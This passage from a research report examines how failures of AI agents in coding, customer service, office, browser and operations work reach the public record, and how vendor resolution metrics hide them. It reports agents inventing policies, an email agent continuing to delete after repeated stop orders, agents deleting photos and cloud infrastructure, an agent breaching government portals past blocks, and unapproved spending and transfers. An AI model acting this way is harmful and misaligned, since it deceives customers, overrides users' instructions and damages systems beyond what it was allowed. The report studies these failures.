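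A more serious gap is faults that the developer never sees. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for security weaknesses, on the project before and after each change. When the agent had written at least 99% of the saved code, changes introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when the human had written all of it. Yet users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts in the Claude Code sessions, where the researchers measured objections, however much of the code the agent wrote. Some of the warnings may be harmless, because a scanner looks for suspicious patterns and can't confirm that an attacker could exploit them.

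Whole sessions can also be missing. Entire's tool logs sessions automatically but publishes a log only when the developer saves some work to the project, so it leaves out sessions that developers abandon in frustration, including some of the worst. The sessions in SWE-chat have an average success score of 73 out of 100, as rated by a language model. Nobody knows how many sessions are missing, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and scored zero, the average would fall to 66, and at 30% it would fall to 51.

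Research on ordinary chat suggests that counting failures by users' objections could miss many of them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failure was clearly visible in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed. Often the user left or accepted a wrong answer that the chatbot had given with complete confidence.

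The 79% is not a reliable estimate for coding agents. Most of the conversations consisted of a single question, which gave the user little opportunity to object, and in longer ones the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. AI models also assigned the labels, and a user who leaves abruptly may have got what she wanted. Developers usually run the code and come back if it fails, which should make objections more common. But if half of the failures in coding sessions drew no objection, the 16,118 episodes would be only half of the total. The share of failures that draw no objection could easily be higher for a support agent whose customers ask one question and close the window.

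Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old single-question prompts to four recent models to test whether this had changed. Failures were much rarer, but most were still invisible. This is a problem for public records because, as agents improve, users may have fewer reasons to check their answers, and the remaining failures may be the ones that look most like successes.

### Public conversations outside coding

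Potts and Sudhof took the conversations they studied from WildChat, a public collection of just over a million exchanges with ChatGPT. Users received free access in return for permission to publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof also mention ShareChat, a newer collection that runs to October 2025. Both collections cover a far wider range of subjects than SWE-chat, and could support research on the kind of false or misleading answers that customers receive.

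Chat transcripts are a poor substitute for recordings of agents. A transcript can show that an assistant gave the wrong returns deadline, but not whether a customer-service agent looked up the wrong order or an office agent sent a message to the wrong person, because the chatbot couldn't look up orders or send messages. A useful recording of those agents would need to include the tool calls and their results alongside the conversation, as SWE-chat does for code.

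Recordings of real users working with agents are scarce, even for coding. Baumann and colleagues compare SWE-chat with ten other datasets of agents' work, none of which contains prompts from real users. Most record agents attempting tasks set by researchers, so they can show how an agent fails a task but not how a user reacts.

Coding sessions are also easier to publish than records of most other agents' work. The developers in SWE-chat had already made their projects public, and a log of how they wrote the code reveals relatively little more once the researchers have removed passwords and names. An office agent's log would contain emails from people who never agreed to take part, and a customer-service log would contain names, orders and complaints that the company has a duty to protect. WildChat gave people free access in return for permission to publish their conversations. A similar offer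 might attract some volunteers, but they could give permission only for their own messages.

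## Evidence on customer-service agents

When a customer-service agent makes a mistake, the customer, the company and the vendor that supplies the agent each have only part of the evidence. The customer sees one conversation and often doesn't know the right answer. The company sees totals, such as the share of conversations that ended without a human, and would have to read the transcripts to learn which answers were wrong. The vendor has logs from many companies but seldom publishes more than an average. In the two best-known cases, the mistake became public because customers had kept the evidence and had a reason to use it.

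### Air Canada's bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver at the airline's reduced bereavement rate. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, quotes the site's chatbot as telling Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the answer linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for a refund within a week.

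Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The company knew about the fault a year before the tribunal published its decision. It also says it offered Moffatt a $200 goodwill coupon. If Moffatt had taken it and dropped the matter, outsiders would probably never have heard of the mistake.

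Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest covering interest and tribunal fees.

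The chatbot's mistake in Moffatt entered the public record because the airline's staff revealed it by refusing the refund, a screenshot proved what the chatbot had written, and the tribunal published its reasons. Such failures usually drop out of the record at one of these stages. The decision concerns one customer, and only Air Canada's logs could show how many other grieving passengers got the same answer, or how many of them paid full fare and gave up when the airline turned them down.

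The case is also weaker evidence about AI than its fame suggests, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. A badly scripted bot could have given the same answer. Even so, a security executive cited in Goldman (2025), *A customer support AI went rogue*, counts the case among those of hallucinating AI chatbots.

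More recent disputes may add to the record. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like policy. But if companies settle more of these claims early to avoid a ruling, fewer will lead to a public decision like Moffatt's.

### Cursor's support bot

In April 2025, users of Anysphere's coding tool Cursor found that switching between devices logged them out. When one of them asked customer support why, an AI system replied in an email signed "Sam". According to eWeek, the email described Cursor as "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", but no such policy existed.

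The news spread on Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News, and Goldman reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, then wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy and blamed "a front-line AI support bot". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces his post, which also said that the company had recently changed how it secured users' sessions and was checking whether this had caused the logouts. The bot had apparently made up a policy to explain logouts that a bug may have caused.

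Cursor's customers were unusually well placed to expose the mistake. Many developers work on more than one machine, so a sudden one-device rule affected them immediately and seemed odd. They also had forums where other users could report the same problem, which showed that the strange email was part of a pattern. The woman with the boots has no similar group with whom to compare returns deadlines.

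The evidence is fragile, however, because the Reddit post that quoted Sam's email has since disappeared. The case is now documented only in news coverage, other people's comments and an entry in the AI Incident Database. That entry, *Incident 1039*, says the bot "allegedly" responded with an invented policy, though Truell had confirmed that the answer was wrong and came from a bot.

A case from 2026 also comes from a technical customer. Albumentations (2026), published on the website of a software library of the same name for preparing images to train AI models, describes an attempt to find out from OpenAI's support whether an approved benefit had reached the author's account. The author sent the text of the approval email and the case number, and asked explicit yes-or-no questions. Four rounds of replies restated the programme's general terms, and nobody checked the account or passed the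 question to a human. The author inferred from the pattern of the replies that an AI agent had written them, so the failure to help is better established than the AI's part in it.

The public record may therefore overrepresent technical people even within customer service. Wang and colleagues found only five customer-facing incidents, and if many of the known cases come from people like Cursor's users, ordinary shoppers and patients are even rarer in the record than customer-facing incidents as a whole.

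### How few customers complain

Most customers who have a bad experience don't tell the company. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports a survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, conducted in the third quarter of 2025. Only 29% said they contacted the organisation directly after a bad experience, 7.5 percentage points fewer than in 2021. Another 30% told no one, up nine points. Qualtrics sells software for collecting customer feedback, so it benefits if companies believe they are missing a lot of it, but the direction of the change is plausible.

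The question covered all bad experiences, whether or not they involved AI. Also, only people who knew that something had gone wrong answered it, so the company must hear about less than 29% of an agent's mistakes.

Complaints that reach a company rarely go further. Wark, in *AI chatbots pushing buttons of weary telco customers*, reports figures from Australia's communications regulator showing that 7.1% of complaints by phone and internet customers went on to the industry's ombudsman, an independent body that settles disputes. That was up from 6.9%, the third quarterly rise in a row. Wark links the complaints to chatbots that trap people in endless loops of questions. But the percentage covers complaints about anything, including bills and broken connections, so it can't show how many involved a chatbot.

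Putting these figures together gives a rough idea of how many mistakes would reach an ombudsman. Suppose that an agent gives 1,000 customers a wrong answer and one in five of them notices, the same invented proportion as in the earlier example of five reporting stages. If 29% of those 200 customers tell the company, it gets 58 complaints. If 7.1% of the complaints go further, the ombudsman gets about four:

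$$1{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.29 \times 0.071 \approx 4.$$

The two measured rates come from different countries and industries, and neither is specific to AI. Still, the calculation shows how a fault that affected a thousand people could reach an official body as a few seemingly unrelated disputes.

Complaints about AI customer service are also growing in China, according to China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026). In *Consumer complaints rise over AI customer service failures*, Xu (2025) quotes a woman from Anhui province who complained on the social network Xiaohongshu that her telecom company's chatbots "keep repeating the same things over and over." More businesses now use such bots, which may explain the rise.

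Public comments on proposed rules are another source of evidence. New York City's consumer protection department proposed new customer-service rules on 20 October 2026, and the public could comment on them. In *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, Brinsa (2026) retells an anonymous comment about a pharmacy. Staff had asked for information so that they could fill a prescription, but leaving it took more than four minutes of yelling at an AI phone system. The commenter would have settled for voicemail and wasn't demanding to speak to a person.

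An incident catalogue would rarely include an anonymous comment with no recording or screenshot. But people can describe what happened to them in a public consultation even if they have no audience and lost too little to justify a tribunal claim, and the city has a reason to read their comments.

A new California law may make this kind of failure easier to prove. From 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Customers can notice a missed callback even if they don't know the company's policies.

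### What consumer surveys measure

Surveys also reach people who would never have complained. But survey results depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and many sponsors sell customer-service products.

In the Qualtrics survey, nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service said they had seen no benefits, almost four times the figure for AI use in general. The release's title refers to a failure rate, but the survey did not check whether any answers were wrong. The woman with the boots might well say that the agent had saved her time, even though its reply was false, and a shopper correctly told that her return was too late might see no benefit.

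Home of Direct Commerce's *AI cynicism threatens loyalty* reports a much less favorable result from another Qualtrics question, with only 35% of consumers worldwide saying AI customer support solves their problem. The two results are compatible if many people found AI support convenient in some way without getting their problem solved. A headline writer could use the first to say that about 80% of customers benefit, or the second to say that about two-thirds don't get a solution.

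Preference surveys are an even less direct measure of failure rates. MarTech Series' *New Pega study suggests businesses using AI aren’t meeting customer expectations…yet* describes a study by the software firm Pega in which 66% of consumers preferred support led by humans, and 77% said they always or often got better outcomes when they dealt only with a person. Some of that difference may be real, but people bring different problems to bots and to staff, and an employee who can approve an exception will produce better outcomes than a bot that can't, even if the bot never says anything false.

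Many customers with a problem don't use the company's agent. The business research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Respondents were about three times as likely to use outside generative AI tools as the company's own chatbot to resolve a service issue. If a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT misstates a shop's returns policy, the customer may still blame the shop, which has no transcript of the conversation and no way to correct the answer.

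### When giving up counts as success

Companies mostly watch the resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent is supposed to have settled by itself. Fin, one of the largest vendors and formerly called Intercom, explains how it calculates this rate in *Reporting metrics & attributes*. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "OK thanks". It is "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for a person or saying that the answer didn't help, so a conversation also counts as resolved when the customer silently gives up.

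If $C$ is the number of confirmed resolutions, $A$ the number of assumed ones and $I$ the number of conversations in which the agent had a chance to help, the published rate is

$$r = \frac{C + A}{I}.$$

The share of customers whose problem the agent really solved is

$$s = \frac{cC + aA}{I},$$

where $c$ and $a$ are the shares of confirmed and assumed resolutions that were genuine. The company knows $r$ automatically. To learn $s$, it would have to check a sample of conversations against its policies and records.

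Suppose a customer-service agent has 1,000 conversations in a month. 250 customers thank it, 450 leave without comment, 100 say the answer was no help and then leave, and 200 ask for a person. The dashboard counts the first two groups as resolved, which gives a resolution rate of 70%. If 150 of the silent customers had given up and 50 of the grateful ones had believed a wrong answer, the agent helped only 500 people, or 50%, but the dashboard would still show 70%.

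A confirmation does not rule out a silent failure. If the woman with the boots types "OK, thanks" after reading that the limit is fourteen days, her conversation moves from the assumed group to the confirmed group, which is supposed to be more reliable.

Other measures are looser. Fin's deflection rate also counts customers who left before getting an answer or after reacting negatively to one. In the invented month, it would be at least 80%. The company's guide, *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, says that deflection does not measure customer outcomes. It also criticizes containment, the share of conversations that end without a human, for not distinguishing satisfied customers from those who gave up in frustration.

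The table compares how three vendors define their main measures.

| Vendor and measure | What counts | Includes people who silently give up? |
|---|---|---|
| Fin, confirmed resolution | The customer replies positively | No |
| Fin, assumed resolution | The customer leaves without objecting or asking for a person | Yes |
| Fin, deflection | Any resolution, or the customer leaves unanswered or unhappy | Yes |
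| Salesforce, resolution | The interaction ends without a handoff to a human | Yes |
| Salesforce, customer-confirmed resolution | The customer confirms that the agent solved the issue | No |
| Zendesk, contained resolution | The agent handles a meaningful request with no human involvement or follow-up | Yes |
| Zendesk, verified resolution | Further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory | Only if the check is wrong |

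Vendors also change how they define resolution rates. Zendesk told clients in *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) that from 18 May their automated resolution rate would include contained as well as verified resolutions, and might therefore rise. In July, Fin stopped counting conversations in which its agent had no opportunity to answer, for instance because the client had told it to pass certain topics to staff. In Fin's example, this raised the rate from 33% (250 resolutions in 750 conversations) to 50% (250 in 500).

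Both companies explained the changes openly, and Fin's change is reasonable, since an agent can't resolve a question that its instructions tell it to hand over. Zendesk still charges only for verified resolutions. But anyone comparing rates from before and after summer 2026 without reading the announcements could mistake the effect of a new formula for an improvement in the agent.

### Published success rates

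The software company Salesforce says its Agentforce agent has handled 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site and resolved 70% of them. The company's post on support metrics defines a resolution as an interaction that ends without a handoff to a human. CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* notes that Salesforce gives no time period or independent audit for the 70%, and advises buyers to ask how often customers reopen a case or contact support again.

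The figure does show that customer-service agents do a lot of work, since 70% of 4.3 million inquiries is about 3 million. If 1% of those had ended with a wrong answer that the customer believed, this one help site would have produced 30,000 silent failures, more than the number of entries in any of the incident catalogues. There is no evidence of what the true share is.

In September 2026, Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin, which has more than 30,000 client companies and claims an average resolution rate of 76% (Salesforce, 2026). The Next Web's *Salesforce acquires Fin, the Intercom-born support-AI firm, for $3.6bn* describes this as 76% of support volume, but Fin defines the rate as covering only conversations in which the agent had a chance to answer. If the agent had that chance in half of all conversations, as in Fin's example, a 76% rate would mean that it resolved 38% of the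 total.

These rates deserve some credit. Fin doesn't count a conversation as resolved if the customer objects or asks for a person, so 76% means that only about a quarter of conversations ended in one of those ways or remained open. Customers with urgent problems would often ask for a human if they could reach one. The pricing also encourages vendors to fix the failures that customers notice. Agentforce's help agent costs $2 per resolution, according to CX Today, and Salesforce charges nothing if the customer asks for a human or leaves negative feedback, though it still earns the $2 when a customer accepts a wrong answer.

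Independent checks of "resolved" conversations are scarce, and their results differ widely. In a post on Fin's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked whether anyone had compared resolved conversations with later emails and phone calls. Fin cancels a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but a customer who phones three days later looks like a new case. evidueMaker disclosed that they were considering building a product to detect this.

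One user replied that audits of about 2,000 conversations a month typically found only a handful in which Fin had claimed a resolution and the customer was still struggling. In those cases, the user said, Fin had nearly always given a good answer that the customer had not followed or had not liked. That is encouraging, although the company was judging its own service. Another participant had occasionally seen Fin mark a conversation as resolved while the customer was clearly still struggling, and blamed the settings. Nobody in the discussion gave a measured rate of customers returning through other channels.

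A Zendesk client reported a much worse result in the comments on *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, saying that about 30% of the 100 real tickets it checked had not been resolved automatically. The complaint concerned automatic replies that suggest help articles, under an earlier rule based on 72 hours of inactivity and an AI check of whether the reply was relevant. The client pointed out that a response might take longer than 72 hours during busy periods. The two audits covered different products and rules, so they can't provide a range for the industry, but they show that a company with access to its own transcripts can check the number of resolutions it pays for.

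### Failures that leave no gap

Data loss is the most common real harm in ROGUE-AI and the Cyera collection, mostly because of coding agents. Almost all the customer-service failures described here are of other kinds, and each kind tends to become known through a different channel.

The famous cases involve false statements because a screenshot can prove what the agent said. The harm comes when the customer acts on the statement, for example by buying a full-price ticket. A developer can often restore a deleted database from a backup, as Lemkin did, but a company can only compensate a customer who has already acted on false information.

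Customers complain most about being unable to reach a human. In the Qualtrics study, half of consumers were concerned that companies' use of AI would prevent them from reaching one. Unlike a false statement, this failure is obvious to the customer. It is rare in the catalogues, probably because each case is minor and a loop of unhelpful replies contains no single damning sentence to quote. The catalogues therefore give the impression that customer-service agents mainly invent policies, even though that is not what customers complain about most.

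Wrong decisions about requests are the hardest to find. Customers may blame a wrongful refusal on the company's policy, and those who get a refund by mistake have no reason to report it. The exception is a wrongly granted request that hurts someone else, as when Meta's support bot let attackers take over Instagram accounts and lock out the owners.

Agents that can issue refunds or cancel subscriptions may also fail without the customer noticing. A participant in the Fin discussion pointed out that a customer may leave happy after reading that a refund is on its way, even if the payment never went through. The company could catch this without relying on the customer by checking its billing system for every resolved conversation in which the agent promised an action, and flagging the cases where nothing had changed. This would do for refunds some of what automated tests do for code, but the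 results would stay inside the company.

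## Evidence on browser, office and operations agents

Browser, office and operations agents submit forms, delete files and move money, so some of their failures are as obvious as an empty database. Few of these have become public. Excluding cases that involved outside influence, ROGUE-AI contains only 19 incidents from enterprise, personal-assistant, browser, payment and cloud settings. The people or companies involved in the best-known cases have given detailed accounts, which often differ from the headlines.

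### Deleted emails and deleted photos

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, gave an OpenClaw assistant access to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, in which an agent running out of room for text replaces the earlier part of its session with a summary. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue said the assistant "lost my original instruction" during compaction.

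Her screenshots show that she asked the assistant at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it to stop in each of the next three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The assistant kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

Accounts of the damage vary. Wang and colleagues put it at more than 200 emails. Fortune (2026) quotes a professor telling an audience at Mobile World Congress, a technology fair in Barcelona, that the agent had deleted "her entire inbox", while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also less certain than most retellings suggest. Compaction is Yue's own diagnosis, and she left open the possibility that a leftover instruction contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed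 all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed something.

A less technical user could also have seen the emails disappearing and typed "stop", as Yue did, but would have had more trouble explaining what happened and might have blamed the wording of her own request. A user who had stepped away while the agent ran would have come back to a tidy inbox and might not have noticed that emails were missing.

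A case from the same month involved Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent. Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, it used a typed command that bypassed the Trash to delete a folder of more than 15,000 family photos, collected over 15 years. Standard recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff helped Davidov recover the photos through iCloud Drive, but the headline still says the AI wiped the memories.

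The evidence comes from Davidov himself, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* treats the deletion as an allegation. But he published a screenshot, quoted by Futurism, in which the agent wrote that it had "made a mistake while reorganizing the photos" and that its script had removed what it took for an empty folder. A user doesn't need technical knowledge to understand that message or to notice that the wedding pictures are missing.

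Another Cowork deletion would have been much harder to spot. iCloud can store a file's contents online and leave only an empty placeholder on the computer. According to the title of a GitHub report that Wang and colleagues cite, Cowork copied such placeholders while reorganising someone's documents and then deleted the originals. The new folders could contain every expected file name, and the owner might discover the loss only when she tried to open a file. The person who reported this used Claude Code's issue tracker, so an office agent's failure became public through a channel built for programmers.

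Oso, a company that sells security controls for agents, includes an office case in its list *AI Agents Gone Rogue*. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, connected OpenClaw to his iMessage account to automate a daily news digest. OpenClaw sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. Anyone would have noticed the failure, but Boyd stopped it by changing the code, which most users couldn't have done.

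### The agent in the Medicare portal

Australia's parliament has published almost 100 pages of emails and texts about an agent that misused a government website. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that the incident happened during internal training and evaluation, so no consumer was using the agent. The incident is therefore better evidence about what an agent can do on websites than about how browser agents fail their users.

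Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from the published documents. On 19 June an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

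On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later, 12 weeks after the breach. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach a week after that, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September.

Albanese said that the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that, according to archived code, the portal itself directed visitors to an entrance that needed no password. It also reported that the files supposedly written to the server could have been charts that the portal generated for every visitor.

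OpenAI's email suggests that the agent did more than open a public page. The company's security team wrote that the model had got the server to run commands submitted through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It had also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The two versions are compatible, because an agent can misuse a page that is open to everyone. The activity logs could show how much it bypassed, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote.

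Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that agents also breached New South Wales's crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. OpenAI admitted that it should have told the government in mid-August. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed unexpected activity on American government sites.

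Outsiders also found some of the activity. Martin describes how Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records from a website-scanning service to link the same groups of agents to attack techniques against other sites in May and June. Transluce found that the agents had been doing ordinary data retrieval, not security work. A less technical person asking for those figures on medical spending would have received an answer with no sign of a break-in.

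There is much less evidence about browser agents used by consumers. Geoffrey Fowler needed no technical skill to notice that OpenAI's Operator had spent $31.43 without his approval, because any shopper could spot such a charge on a bank statement. Three of the five browser incidents in ROGUE-AI that involved no outside influence are of this type, in which an agent takes a consequential step that should have needed a confirmation or a limit. In the other two, the agent went beyond its task.

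### A very large tip

The wallet case was public almost from the start because the agent's owner designed it to be. In February 2026, Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana, the goal of turning the money into $1 million, and an X account to document its progress. According to SolanaFloor, Pash worked at OpenAI and had been head of AI at Cline, a coding-agent startup.

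A stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $300) for his uncle's tetanus treatment. It sent him its entire holding of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value depends mostly on online popularity. SolanaFloor valued the transfer at roughly $441,000, while DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* put it at about $250,000 "on paper".

HODL FM reproduces Pash's post sharing a "little retrospective" on 23 February. According to DEXTools' summary of his explanation, a session reset made the agent lose track of its balance. Wang and colleagues describe the hazard as a token amount in the wrong unit. Both explanations may be right, but they would require different fixes, although a limit on transfer size would have helped in either case.

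Anyone who looked at the wallet's balance would have noticed the loss, even if they knew nothing about software. But a company's payment agent doesn't post its transfers on social media. If it paid a supplier twice, probably only the two companies' accounts departments would find out, and the supplier might not report the overpayment right away.

### Amazon's outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed after engineers used Kiro, the company's own coding agent, to make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption that mainly affected China.

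Amazon published a reply blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the event as extremely limited, saying that one service had failed in one of its 39 regions. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending. The reply gives no duration, so the 13-hour figure relies on the newspaper's sources. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, and that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

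Amazon's explanation accounts for why the agent was able to do damage, but not for why it chose to delete the environment, if the unnamed sources are right that it did. The outage may have required both an overly broad role and a bad decision by the agent. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have made the same mistake by hand, but that doesn't show that one would have. The company also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", which concedes that they were involved.

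The report of an earlier incident is even harder to check. According to Gizmodo, the incident affected no customer-facing service and so went unnoticed outside AWS. Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false". It later disputed reports that AI-written code had caused several outages on its shopping site, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

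Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the December outage. A finance manager who opened Cost Explorer that day would presumably have found missing or stale figures and tried again later, and nothing on the page would have shown that an agent was involved. Unnamed sources made this case public, not the people affected, and without those sources it would probably have stayed inside the company.

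### Coding by tool, operations by consequence

Kiro is a coding agent, but the outage hit a live cloud service, so whether it counts as a coding failure or an operations failure depends on whether incidents are sorted by tool or by consequence. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident in two forms, one with a coding agent that had a command line and one with an operations agent that had cloud tools.

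The deletion at DataTalks.Club raises the same problem. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes Claude Code running commands in Terraform, a tool for setting up and removing cloud servers, during a migration. The commands deleted the live site's infrastructure and its backups. The OECD's title attributes the deletion to the assistant, but Alexey Grigorev, who founded the site, called his own account "How I Dropped Our Production Database".

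In a small collection, coding agents' share of failures can depend heavily on whether failures are classified by the tool involved or the system affected. By tool, coding agents account for five of the seven agent failures in Atherton's batch from February to April 2026, or 71%. But three of those five, the outage at Amazon and the deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, hit live business systems. Counting them as operations failures leaves coding with two of the seven, or 29%.

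Reclassifying a single incident changes small categories the most. ROGUE-AI, a larger catalogue, has 67 coding incidents and two in cloud operations. Moving the DataTalks.Club case from coding to cloud operations would shrink the coding group by 1.5% and enlarge the cloud group by 50%. A reader interested in operations agents could therefore miss much of the relevant evidence by looking only at the cloud operations category.

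Cowork, an office agent, also blurs the boundary with coding agents. It deleted the photos with a programmer's command, and reports of its faults appear on a coding agent's issue tracker.

Sorting by tool is more useful for explaining which failures become public, because the tool largely determines who is watching and what records they have. Grigorev could see the commands that removed his servers, while his students would have noticed only that the site was down. Sorting by consequence is better for estimating what agents might do to a company's operations. In either case, usage has to be sorted the same way as the failures. Anthropic classified 17% of Claude Code sessions as operating software, so someone who moves server deletions out of coding should move those sessions out too.

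### Who reported the failures

Failures outside coding may become public mainly when the person affected is technical. The table covers the five main cases and Fowler's purchase.

| Case | Kind | Who made it public | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw emails | Office | Summer Yue, the user | Director of alignment at Meta |
| Cowork photos | Office | Nick Davidov, the user | Venture capitalist, or developer according to Futurism |
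| Operator purchase | Browser | Geoffrey Fowler, the user | Technology columnist |
| Medicare portal | Browser | Australia's prime minister, after OpenAI notified the agency | Politician; OpenAI's security staff found the breach |
| Wallet transfer | Operations | Nik Pash, the agent's creator | OpenAI employee who had worked on coding agents |
| AWS outage | Operations, or coding by tool | Unnamed sources, through the Financial Times | Amazon employees, according to The Stack |

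Only four of the six cases became public through the agent's own user, so the test covers only four people. Yue and Pash clearly have technical jobs. Fowler writes about technology, and news accounts differ on Davidov's job. The lost photos belonged to Davidov's wife, but he publicised the loss.

Two out of four isn't much of a pattern. Suppose that 28% of these agents' users had technical jobs, the share that Yang and colleagues found among adopters of Comet's browser agent. If everyone were equally likely to publicise a failure, at least two of four reporters would be technical about 31% of the time:

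$$1 - 0.72^4 - 4 \times 0.28 \times 0.72^3 \approx 0.31.$$

If Fowler and Davidov count as technical, all four users do, which would happen only 0.6% of the time if 28% of users were technical ($0.28^4$). That figure is too low, because a definition broad enough to include columnists and investors would cover more than 28% of users. OpenClaw's early users were also probably more technical than Comet's. If half of them were technical, we would expect two or more out of four. These calculations also treat the cases as a random sample, although they were included because they became famous.

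Boyd would count as another technical user, although it's unclear from Oso's list who first reported his case. The GitHub report about iCloud placeholders might come from one too, since its author knew which commands had destroyed the files. Neither case makes the test much more reliable, because technical people's failures tend to end up in lists like Oso's and trackers like GitHub's.

The prominence of the people involved explains some of these cases at least as well as their skill does. Yue's job made the story ironic, and headlines led with it. A dentist whose AI assistant deleted 200 emails could have posted the same screenshots without anyone debating them on a stage in Barcelona. Pash had an audience because he had promised a spectacle, and Fowler had one through a newspaper column.

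The other two cases don't fit the idea at all, because nobody affected reported them. Insiders knew what had happened, and the public learned of one case through a leak and the other through a government announcement. Technical skill isn't always necessary either, since Jake Moffatt exposed Air Canada's chatbot with a screenshot and a claim at a small-claims tribunal. The evidence is consistent with technical users being over-represented outside coding, but six cases are too few to tell by how much, or whether the cause is their skills, their audiences or the kinds of people who use these agents.

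### Failures that look like finished work

In most of these cases, something disappeared or someone could see a payment. Agents doing the same jobs can also fail without leaving such signs.

Suppose an office agent adds up a department's quarterly expenses but leaves out a sheet that a colleague added late. The total looks as plausible as the correct one. The manager gave the job to an agent because she didn't want to do the sums herself, so she is unlikely to redo them. If an auditor finds the omission a year later, he will probably blame the person whose name is on the report.

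A wrongly archived email is even harder to notice, because the recipient doesn't know it arrived and the sender may take the lack of a reply for rudeness. Yue saw the deletions as they happened, and she had forbidden them. If she had instead let the assistant choose which emails to archive, and it had archived five important messages along with 200 unimportant ones, the result would have looked like what she had asked for.

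Purchases have a similar problem. The woman with the boots might ask a browser agent to find her a better pair, and it might pay $6 more than another store charges for the same pair. The boots fit, and she would learn about the lower price only by doing the search she had delegated. If this happened in 200,000 of a million purchases, customers would lose $1.2 million in total, nearly three times the higher estimate of what Pash's agent gave away, but no single customer would lose enough to write a post about it.

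Operations agents can make mistakes that people notice only when they compare two sets of records. An agent might pay an invoice twice, order stock for the wrong warehouse or keep an unused server running. The company may find the error when it reconciles its accounts, but by then it may not be able to tell whether a clerk, a supplier, old software or the agent caused it. The company would investigate a payment of $441,000 to a stranger, but it might write off a duplicate payment of $80.

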